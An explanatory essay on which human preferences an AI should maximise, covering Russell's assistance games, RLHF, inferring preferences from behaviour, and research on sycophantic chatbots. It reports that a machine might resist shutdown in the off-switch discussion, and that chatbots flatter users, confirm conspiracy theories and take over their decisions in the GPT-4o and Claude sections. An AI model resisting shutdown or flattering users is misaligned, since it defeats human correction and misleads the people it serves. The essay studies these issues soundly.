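# Which Human Preferences an AI Should Maximise

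## The proposal that an AI should maximise human preferences

Alignment researchers try to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act in the interests of the people they affect. Any such system needs an account of what those interests are. Economists and moral philosophers have long offered one, which is that things go well for people to the extent that they get what they prefer. On this account, a beneficial AI works out what people prefer and brings about as much of it as it can.

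Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, set out the best-known version of the proposal in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and has since defended it in essays and talks. The proposal is attractive because engineers can begin without a theory of the good life, but they still have to decide whose preferences count, which of those preferences to include, and how much weight to give them.

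### From fixed objectives to three principles

Russell begins with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and a machine counts as intelligent if its actions tend to achieve it. A route planner's objective is to minimise travel time, and a chess program's is to win. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he observes that control theorists, statisticians and economists use the same model. It works well when the objective is complete, as it is in chess, but people always leave something out when they specify an objective for a hospital or a home. King Midas made this mistake when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold without excluding his food and his daughter.

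An incomplete objective would matter less if people could step in and correct it. Russell thinks a capable machine with a fixed objective would resist, because it achieves less of its objective if someone switches it off. That holds for nearly any objective, including a harmless one such as fetching coffee. As Russell puts it, in a line Rohin Shah repeats in a newsletter summary of the book, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". So a machine that plans well will find it useful to keep people away from the off switch, even if it has no survival instinct and whatever its builders intended. Protests would not help either, since the objective gives them no weight.

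Russell's favourite present-day example is the software that selects posts on social media, whose objective is to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing people what they like or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict, and Russell argues that it learns to do the second. He supports this with a magazine article he co-wrote, so the example is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than as evidence of a measured effect.

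One might conclude that engineers should simply specify the objective better. Russell draws the opposite conclusion. In an interview that InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported, he called a machine that knows exactly what people want an unattainable goal. His alternative is a machine that knows it does not know. It rests on three principles:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
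2. At the start, it is unsure what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

"Behave" is broad here. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts commands, requests, permissions and inaction as evidence of preferences, and even the artifacts and social structures that people have built. "Preferences" is broad too. In a reply printed in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that he avoids the word "values" because readers take it to mean a moral code that somebody will install. He wants the machine to predict which life each person would prefer, down to the right pizza, which in principle means billions of models, one for each person on Earth.

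Russell and his colleagues made the three principles precise as an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what the payoff depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps this set-up, with an objective that the human knows and the robot at first does not.

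Russell's lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI* describe a human who values each paperclip at 49 cents and each staple at 51 cents, and a robot that knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. On the first move alone, two staples are best, at $1.02 against $1.00 for one of each. But a robot that sees two staples will infer that the human cares mainly about staples and will make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. The human does best by making what looks like a slightly worse choice, because the robot uses that choice to infer what the human values.

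Uncertainty can also give the robot a reason to let a human switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as the off-switch game, which Shah describes. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 70 percent chance of being worth +4 to the human and a 30 percent chance of being worth −6. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows her own preferences will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Waiting is best because the human has information that the robot lacks. A robot that is certain the plan is worth +4 gains nothing by waiting, and it does better to act at once if the human sometimes presses the off switch by mistake.

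In *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), its award citation for Russell, the AI researchers' association AAAI describes machines that solve assistance games as provably beneficial. Russell himself makes the narrower claim that, under certain assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs, its value to the human is not negative. This result depends heavily on those assumptions. Shah reports a paper by Ryan Carey showing that a robot with mistaken beliefs about the human's wishes may disobey an instruction to shut down. He also reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on alignment, who argues that the robot defers only while it has something left to learn, and then maximises its best estimate of what people want, much as a standard machine maximises the objective in its program.

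Shah answers that this does harm only if the estimate is wrong. That seems right, but it leaves open what the machine should be estimating. A machine that has finished learning will pursue "human preferences" as its designers defined them, and its initial uncertainty will not correct a bad definition.

### Preference, utility and pleasure

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome over another. For example, Ana shares a household with Ben and Chloe and has an exam tomorrow. She would rather have a quiet evening than play poker, and would rather play poker than have a party. Russell's technical definition is much broader. It covers "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", meaning that a person ranks whole courses of events, each with some chance of happening.

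A ranking leaves out how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Utility is a number that represents this strength, and researchers usually measure it by offering gambles. For example, Ana could choose between poker for certain and a gamble that yields the quiet evening with probability *p* and the party otherwise. She takes the gamble if *p* is close to 1 and poker if it is close to 0. At some value in between she is indifferent, and that value shows where poker lies between her best and worst outcomes.

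Suppose the point is *p* = 0.5. If the quiet evening has utility 7 and the party has utility 1, then poker has utility 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4. If the point were *p* = 0.9 instead, poker would have utility 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4, and Ana would be nearly as happy with poker as with the quiet evening. In both cases she ranks the quiet evening first, poker second and the party third.

The sum in this calculation is an expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as an average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, one can describe that person as maximising expected utility. One condition is transitivity, which requires that someone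 who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

The method cannot compare one person's gains with another's. Gambles fix the relative spacing of Ana's scores, but not their zero or unit, so 100, 50 and 0 would describe her choices as well as 7, 4 and 1. Her gambles and Ben's therefore do not show whether she gains more from a quiet evening than he gains from poker.

A deeper objection is that people may have no utility function to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises this objection against Russell in particular, because his machine is uncertain about which utility function a person has but assumes that the person has one. The objection is right about the mathematics, but how much damage it does depends on how often real preferences break the conditions for having a utility function, and a model can be useful while being somewhat false. A further difficulty is that preferences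 change over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to differ from one round to the next but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant in that model cannot influence them, though a real one might. Russell lists this among the unsolved problems, since a machine could gradually shift people's preferences towards things that are easier to provide.

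Preference utilitarianism is the view in moral philosophy that one should maximise the satisfaction of everyone's preferences. R. M. Hare defended it, as did Peter Singer for much of his career. Earlier, classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to maximise pleasure and minimise pain. The meaning of "utility" in economics changed similarly. In the nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons took it to be a quantity of happiness, but modern economists use the word for a mathematical summary of what a person prefers.

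The two kinds of utilitarian usually give the same advice, because people usually prefer pleasure to pain. They disagree when somebody wants something other than an experience. Suppose Ana fails her exam, and an AI could persuade her for the rest of her life that she had passed. She would feel better, so an AI that maximised pleasure would have a reason to do it. But Ana wanted to pass, and that preference remains unsatisfied however cheerful she is. A preference utilitarian can also respect someone's choice of difficult, worrying work over a more pleasant life, without having to show that the work will bring more pleasure in the end.

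Russell's first principle is close to preference utilitarianism, though he leaves open how a machine should combine the preferences of many people. When Gardels objected that humanity shares no single set of values, Russell answered that a simple AI that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would not need a shared set. It would base a choice that affected only Americans on American preferences, and likewise for Chinese people. He wrote that a choice affecting both groups will involve tradeoffs whoever makes it. This is a fair reply to the charge of imposing one moral code, but it does not settle how to make those tradeoffs.

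### How chatbots learn from human judgements

Assistance games remain largely a research programme. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) reported progress in the video game Minecraft but said it was too early to tell people to throw away their chatbots. Chatbots are instead trained on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves a model towards outputs that people rate higher. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes RLHF, which Paul Christiano helped invent, as a key technique behind ChatGPT.

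In its basic form, RLHF has three steps. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they think is better. Next, engineers use these judgements to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The difference between two scores determines the probability that a person would pick one answer over the other. In the usual formula, equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance, and an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73 percent chance of being picked. Finally, the main model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

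Like Russell's scheme, RLHF takes its information about preferences from human behaviour. It lacks his second principle, because the main model's training treats the score as a fixed objective. The raters also judge pieces of text rather than rank possible futures. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian outlet ERR Novaator, Russell complained that this kind of training produces chatbots that aim to please, giving the answers users expect even when they are false.

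### Three people and one evening

In the household example, Ana, Ben and Chloe have an AI that picks one plan for the evening, and the plan binds all three. The choices are a quiet evening, poker for money, and a party. The example assumes for now that the AI knows everyone's utilities and that somebody has already put them on a common scale from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
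| Quiet evening | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Poker for money | 4 | 10 | 3 | 17 |
| Party | 1 | 5 | 10 | 16 |

Each of them has a different favourite, so a vote would end in a three-way tie. An AI that takes the numbers at face value and adds them up chooses poker, which beats the party by one point, with the quiet evening last.

Two facts make that result hard to accept. Ben is a compulsive gambler, so his 10 for poker is the preference of someone whom gambling harms. And 6 of Chloe's 10 points for the party come from spoiling Ana's night before the exam. An AI that corrected Ben's preference or left out Chloe's spite would add up different numbers. Poker led by only one point, so the party would have won if Ben had given poker an 8.

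Giving each of the three a separate AI would not avoid the problem, because an AI that serves only one person does the most for owners who care least about others. In an example from Russell that Shah relays, Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, so her loyal AI arranges for Ivan to be even later.

Before the household AI can choose an evening, its designers must decide how to infer preferences from what Ana, Ben and Chloe do and say, how to correct preferences that rest on ignorance or error, and which preferences, if any, to leave out. They also need a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss, and a rule that combines the results into one choice.

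## Reading preferences from choices, ratings and statements

In the household table, the AI was assumed to know already how much Ana, Ben and Chloe wanted each plan. A real AI would have to infer this from evidence. It could watch what they choose, ask them to rate an evening as it happens, or ask them at another time what they want or whether they are glad about what they did.

Choices, ratings and later statements can conflict even for one person. Suppose Ben, given a choice between poker and a quiet evening, picks poker nine times out of ten. While playing he rates the game 8 out of 10, and the next morning he says it deserved a 2. An AI that goes by his choices might keep his score at 10, so poker wins with 17 points. If it uses his rating of 8, poker drops to 15 and the party wins with 16. If it uses the 2 he gave the next morning, poker comes last with 9.

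### What each kind of evidence captures

Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for preferences inferred from choices. Choices are plentiful, and because they usually require giving something up, they can expose wants that a person would not admit to or could not put into words. But people also choose out of habit, by mistake, or because nothing better is on offer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate and wine. An AI that treated those prices as accurate measures of preference would wrongly conclude that a person's social security number affects how much they like chocolate.

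Ratings include a thumbs-up, stars, and the comparisons between answers that raters make in RLHF. They record how something strikes a person at the time, which choices often do not, since people finish many meals they dislike. But people give ratings before they know the consequences. Someone who asks a chatbot how to handle a quarrel can tell at once whether the advice is pleasant to read, but not whether it will end the quarrel.

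Stated preferences are what people say they want. Statements are the only way for an AI to learn that a person wishes she had stopped scrolling an hour ago, or that she wants something nobody has offered her. But they take little effort to make, and people adjust them to sound respectable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which changing the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. A sincere statement can also rest on a false belief, which is one reason some philosophers ask what people would prefer if they were better informed.

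### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an AI cannot separate people's preferences from their mistakes just by watching them, however long it watches. They model a person as two parts. A reward function, *R*, represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. Together, *R* and *p* produce a policy, π, which is a rule for what the person does in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. The AI has to infer *R* from π. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI knows π perfectly.

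Even then, the same policy fits all of these descriptions:

- The person is rational and always takes the action with the highest reward. The reward is 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The person is anti-rational and always takes the action with the lowest reward. The reward is −1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The person wants nothing. Every reward is 0, and the planner produces π regardless.

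Ben may love poker and pursue it well, hate poker and fail completely to avoid it, or want nothing and play by reflex. Watching him for another evening will not help, because all three descriptions always predict the same behaviour. Any reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway. Whatever the AI does on Ben's behalf, there is some reward function that fits his behaviour and under which his loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

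Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, does not work here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that generates them. Running the planner on the reward function generates π, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than π itself. Each of the three odd descriptions is π plus a few lines of code, so each is about as simple as a description can be. A sensible account of Ben is probably longer, because it has to specify which of his choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Simplicity also fails to distinguish the sensible account from one in which Ben wants the opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only two minus signs.

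The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is longer, and support this with evidence of how intricate human biases are.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants the money and calls because the odds favour her. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, and she calls because his confidence suggests he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

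Armstrong and Mindermann agree that Alice's friends would soon find out which it was, for example by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. But they argue that her friends can do this only because they already share assumptions about how people pursue their goals. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable way to act and cannot be learned from observation alone. This seems right, and it applies to speech too. What Ben says about poker is part of his behaviour, and an anti-rational Ben might say the opposite of what he meant. Asking him helps only if the AI assumes that his statements indicate what he wants.

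### What the extra assumptions cost

The simplest way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that people are rational and so prefer whatever they choose. This assumption treats every mistake as a preference. It implies, for example, that a student who fails an exam she could have passed wanted to fail.

Researchers more often assume noisy rationality, which means that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip at random, more often when the options are close. The formula that turns a reward model's scores into probabilities is a version of this assumption, and it can also be used to infer scores from choices. If Ben picks poker over a quiet evening nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and the formula puts poker ahead by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 points. The result is the same whether Ben loves the game or cannot stop playing. Random slips average out as the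 AI collects more data, but compulsions and biases do not, so the AI becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

Another approach is to build particular biases into the planner. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planning and for a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and estimated people's biases and preferences together. But somebody must decide beforehand which biases people have and what form they take. The AI may then mistake any bias missing from the list for a preference.

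Designers could instead ask people which of their own choices were mistakes. This seems the most respectful option, but people's answers can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational response to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

Inferring preferences from choices, ratings and statements requires some assumption about how these reflect what people prefer, and an engineer who keeps the standard formula is also making one. The choice of assumption matters little when the three kinds of evidence agree, but several studies of widely used products have found that they disagree.

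### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Russell gave no measurements for his example of software that maximises clicks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) supplied some for Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. It used this behaviour as its evidence of what people wanted.

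In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one, so their behaviour clearly favours the engagement ranking. When asked, however, users rated its tweets only very slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The engagement ranking also selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24).

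Milli and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking exploits automatic reactions that users would not endorse on reflection. It could also be that people enjoy angry politics and are embarrassed to say so. The survey cannot rule this out, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains why more data of the same kind could not either. But anyone who favours this second explanation still has to explain why users would misreport their tastes mainly about politics.

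The researchers also tested what would happen if Twitter used statements instead. They kept the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty the user had judged. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the selection contained much less of it and avoided the extra tilt towards the user's own side. However, that rule adds a goal the users had not stated.

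These results come from a single moment and a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, but weaker evidence about how a whole platform would look if it ranked by what users say they want.

### Flattering advice and the ratings it receives

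Chatbot companies rely less on how long users linger and more on ratings, but ratings have their own bias. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them too much. They first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models affirmed the user's actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases in which the forum had ruled against them.

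The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of those disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title).

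| Effect of the affirming reply, compared with the critical one | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted their source more. They also said they were more likely to come back, so a company that tracked both ratings and return visits would have been misled by both. The second study reused replies from the first and found effects in the same direction, which were smaller on how people judged the dispute but larger on quality ratings, trust and willingness to return. That makes a fluke less likely, although the same team ran both studies. The researchers also told some participants in the second study that a person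 had written the reply. These participants rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but the flattery influenced both groups about equally.

An important limitation is that the experiments compare flattery with criticism rather than with balanced advice. They included no neutral chatbot because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to think they had done nothing wrong. The experiments showed that replies that make people less willing to make amends get higher ratings. It is plausible that those people would regret it, but the researchers did not ask anyone weeks later whether the advice had served them well.

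### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had already run into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and users soon found that the model praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

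OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went with the positive signals from users. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and it began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first public explanation, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

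OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can say how much that data contributed to the problem. The decision to release is clearer evidence, because OpenAI had favourable ratings and unfavourable expert judgements, chose to follow the ratings, and later said this was the wrong decision.

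### Ratings and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in ordinary use. The Anthropic-led study covered 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to disempower the user, which the researchers define as giving the user false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over their personal decisions. Human raters checked a sample, and over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs on a four-level scale.

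Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1 percent of those about software.

In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This matches the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but with real users and their own problems. Sharma and colleagues add that it could also mean that many people genuinely like to defer to an adviser. People who leave feedback may also differ from those who do not.

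Some users later contradicted their approval. After sending romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, they returned to write that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The researchers could not measure how common such regret is, because they saw it only when a user expressed it in the same conversation. Regret also does not reliably follow a harmful conversation. Most users who had acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed went on believing it, so they would have given the conversation another good rating if asked later whether it had helped.

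### Signs that a system relies on the wrong evidence

It is a warning sign when people use a system more but their answers about whether it gives them what they want do not improve. Averages can hide this. Twitter's ranking did slightly better than the chronological one overall but worse on politics, and the troubling conversations with Claude were concentrated in personal topics, which make up a small share of its use. Designers should therefore compare the evidence topic by topic, especially where people are upset or cannot easily check what the AI tells them.

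Another sign is advice that changes depending on who asks. A tester can check for this by describing the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each side. If the chatbot tells each party that the other is to blame, at least one of them has received bad advice, even though both may give it a thumbs-up. In a real quarrel, the other person never rates the answer.

Designers should also be wary of treating silence as satisfaction. A user who regrets following some advice may never return, so a company that wants to learn about such regrets has to ask days or weeks later. When people who know the product well dislike a version that users rate highly, as happened with GPT-4o, the company has reason to delay the release and find out why. OpenAI has since said it will block releases based on such judgements even when its user tests look good.

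It also helps to ask what Ben would have to do for the household AI to conclude that he does not want to play poker. If only quitting would be enough, the AI cannot represent a compulsion, and it will keep arranging poker nights for him however often he says he wishes it wouldn't.

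## Correcting preferences for ignorance and error

Ben may want to play poker partly because he believes he roughly breaks even, when his bank statements show he lost $3,000 last year. If the household AI acts on his current preference, it helps him act on a mistake. If it acts on the preference he would have after seeing the statements, it has to estimate that preference and justify following the estimate while Ben is still asking to play poker.

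### Manifest and "true" preferences

The economist John Harsanyi (1977) defended this kind of correction in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He begins with a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for them. He accepts that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, but he thinks this can only mean that what they are now seeking conflicts with their own preferences at some deeper level.

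Harsanyi uses "manifest preferences" for those a person's behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning, or emotions that make rational choice difficult at the time. A person's "true" preferences are the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wants utilitarians to count only true preferences, excluding antisocial ones such as malice.

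A later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, replaces the term "true preferences" with "informed preferences", because the definition depends on information. In its example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works best. Medicine A would cure him, while B would do almost nothing. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A, and it seems odd to say that a doctor who gives him B has given him what he wants.

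Ignorance can also hide things a person would enjoy. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, though the marriage would make her miserable, and a person who would love pineapple but does not know it. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of informed preferences to the intuitions that nothing can be good for a person unless it is connected with what moves her, and that her motives improve when she understands the facts.

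Suppose Ben would lower his score for poker from 10 to 6 if he saw his bank statements. Poker's total then falls from 17 to 13, and the party wins with 16. But if Ben already knows what he has lost, has thought about it carefully and still gives poker a 10, the AI has nothing to correct and poker wins. Harsanyi's test contains no rule that gambling is bad or that comfort is good. He mentions that Freud, dying in great pain, refused strong painkillers because he preferred to think clearly. Another patient who knew the same facts might reasonably choose the drug, and Harsanyi would accept both choices.

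### Harsanyi's dispute with Scanlon

The philosopher Tim Scanlon thought this approach gives preferences too much importance. He held that well-being depends on substantive goods, such as friendship and knowledge, which people want because they understand that these goods are good. If Scanlon is right, an AI could aim at the goods directly and treat preferences as a rough guide to them.

Harsanyi replies that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who took no pleasure in company, even if they understood that a friend can be useful. He thinks friendship is good for human beings because it satisfies desires that nearly all of them share, and that the same is true of the other substantive goods. He complains that Scanlon's theory does not explain what makes these goods valuable in themselves. People with the same basic desires still rank them differently. For example,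 two people may both want a good job and a close family but divide their time between them very differently.

Harsanyi gives the example of Peter, a gifted young man who could become either a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. Someone else could reasonably say that Peter has chosen wrongly if he has misjudged his abilities, his chances of finding a job, or how long his interest will last. But saying that mathematics is the nobler subject would not be a criticism of his choice if Peter doesn't want to choose on that basis. A fairly usable rule for an AI is therefore that a correction must identify a factual mistake the person has made.

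Informed preferences are hypothetical, so nobody can observe them directly. Harsanyi suggests two ways to estimate them. An observer can work from what the person already wants, as when a doctor assumes that Ron wants to recover. Or the observer can look at what knowledgeable people prefer and assume that the person would agree with them if he were better informed.

The latter method is risky. Harsanyi exempts people with a special disability that stops them from enjoying what others enjoy, such as those who find it hard to keep friends. Someone who is simply content with few friends does not clearly fit this exception, so an AI could overrule her by citing what most people like. That seems hard to reconcile with preference autonomy. Álvaro de Vita's *Individual preferences and social justice* instead openly gives up the subjective standard and argues for comparing people's well-being on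 a basis that does not depend on their preferences.

### Brandt's and Railton's tests

Harsanyi's definition does not explain how information would change a preference. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure for this, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person considers what will probably happen if she satisfies a desire and what will happen if she does not. She pictures these consequences as vividly as she can, repeatedly over a period of time. The desire is rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades.

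Harsanyi rejects this test because of cases like drug addiction. An addict may conclude that she would be much better off without the drug and still crave it as much as ever. Brandt's procedure then classes the craving as rational, because facts did not remove it. Harsanyi asks why she should let a psychological procedure override her own judgement when she could still try medication or hypnosis. Similarly, Ben could look at his bank statements every evening for a month, decide that poker is ruining him, and still want to play.

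Any test based only on what a fully informed person would want has a different problem, because being fully informed changes what a person needs. Ana wants a quiet evening to revise for her exam. A fully informed Ana would already know all the answers, so she would have no reason to revise and might well prefer the party. It would be absurd for the AI to conclude that the party is better for the Ana who has to sit the exam.

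Harsanyi discusses a milder case of this kind, from the philosopher James Griffin. A man dislikes caviar now but would love it if he trained his palate. Harsanyi says the man has an informed preference for eating caviar with a trained palate, but not for eating it with his current one. On this view, the informed judge has to take the person's actual condition into account.

Peter Railton built this requirement into the test. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) states his view that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The informed Ana now considers what is best for an Ana who does not know the material and has an exam in the morning, rather than choosing an evening for herself. She wants that Ana to want a quiet evening. Railton's test concerns what an informed adviser would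 want for Ana, which may differ from what Ana, as she is now, wishes she wanted.

Shemmer argues that this version is also limited, because my informed self could not reasonably want me to have a desire that would be irrational given what I know. I must be able to come to the new desire rationally, so the advice is limited by the information my informed self could reliably convey to me. Suppose an AI has worked out from thousands of games that Ben will lose, but Ben cannot follow the analysis and has no good reason to trust it. On Shemmer's reading, what is good for Ben then depends partly on whether the AI can explain itself.

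### Whether one person could compare every possible life

Ron needs to know only one medical fact, but a choice of career or partner depends on what whole lives would be like. Rosati (1995) calls the theories of Brandt, Railton and John Rawls "Ideal Advisor" theories because they rely on an adviser who sees all of a person's possible lives and picks the best. She and David Sobel doubt that such an adviser could exist.

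Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. If the adviser learns about each life from a description, it may leave out what being a monk or a parent is like, which could be what would have changed her mind. If she instead lives each life in turn, the order matters, because a village seems different to someone who has spent ten years in a capital city. Some ways of life also depend on never having known the alternatives. One could wipe her memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end, but it is hard to see why someone who suddenly remembers thousands of lives should be a sound judge of them, particularly if she valued different things in each. She might also find the actual person's prospects so poor by comparison that she thought him better off dead.

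These difficulties rest on Sobel's claim, quoted in Murphy (1999), that the limitations the theory removes help to shape people's capacity to value things as they do. Rosati's objection starts from character. A shy woman cannot find out what it is like to enjoy a career in politics while remaining shy. If the adviser keeps the woman's temperament, she cannot appreciate some lives, but if she takes on a new temperament for each life, she is no longer clearly the same person, and the woman may wonder why the adviser's opinion should count. I think this is the harder objection to answer, because it would remain even if someone could build a mind large enough to hold all the memories.

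*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the single adviser with a parliament. The post proposes simulating many versions of a person, who start from different times in her life and develop along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade with one another. No single mind then has to hold every life, but somebody still has to decide which versions take part. A comment under the post suggests that the "better off dead" verdict comes from a known bias. People feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, so an adviser who compares an ordinary life with the best possible one sees the ordinary life as a terrible loss. The commenter would remove this bias before giving the adviser any new information.

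Another reply, from a commenter on *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum summary of Sobel's paper, is to drop the adviser and study why people's desires change as they learn more. The causes might turn out to be familiar ones, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, and researchers could then use them directly to predict what a better-informed person would want. This resembles Harsanyi's appeal to basic desires. One advantage is that researchers could test it on real people, for example by comparing what people want before and after they move abroad.

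Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strongest against the idea that full information defines what is good for a person. They are much weaker in Ron's case, because nobody has to compare whole lives to see that he wants the medicine that works.

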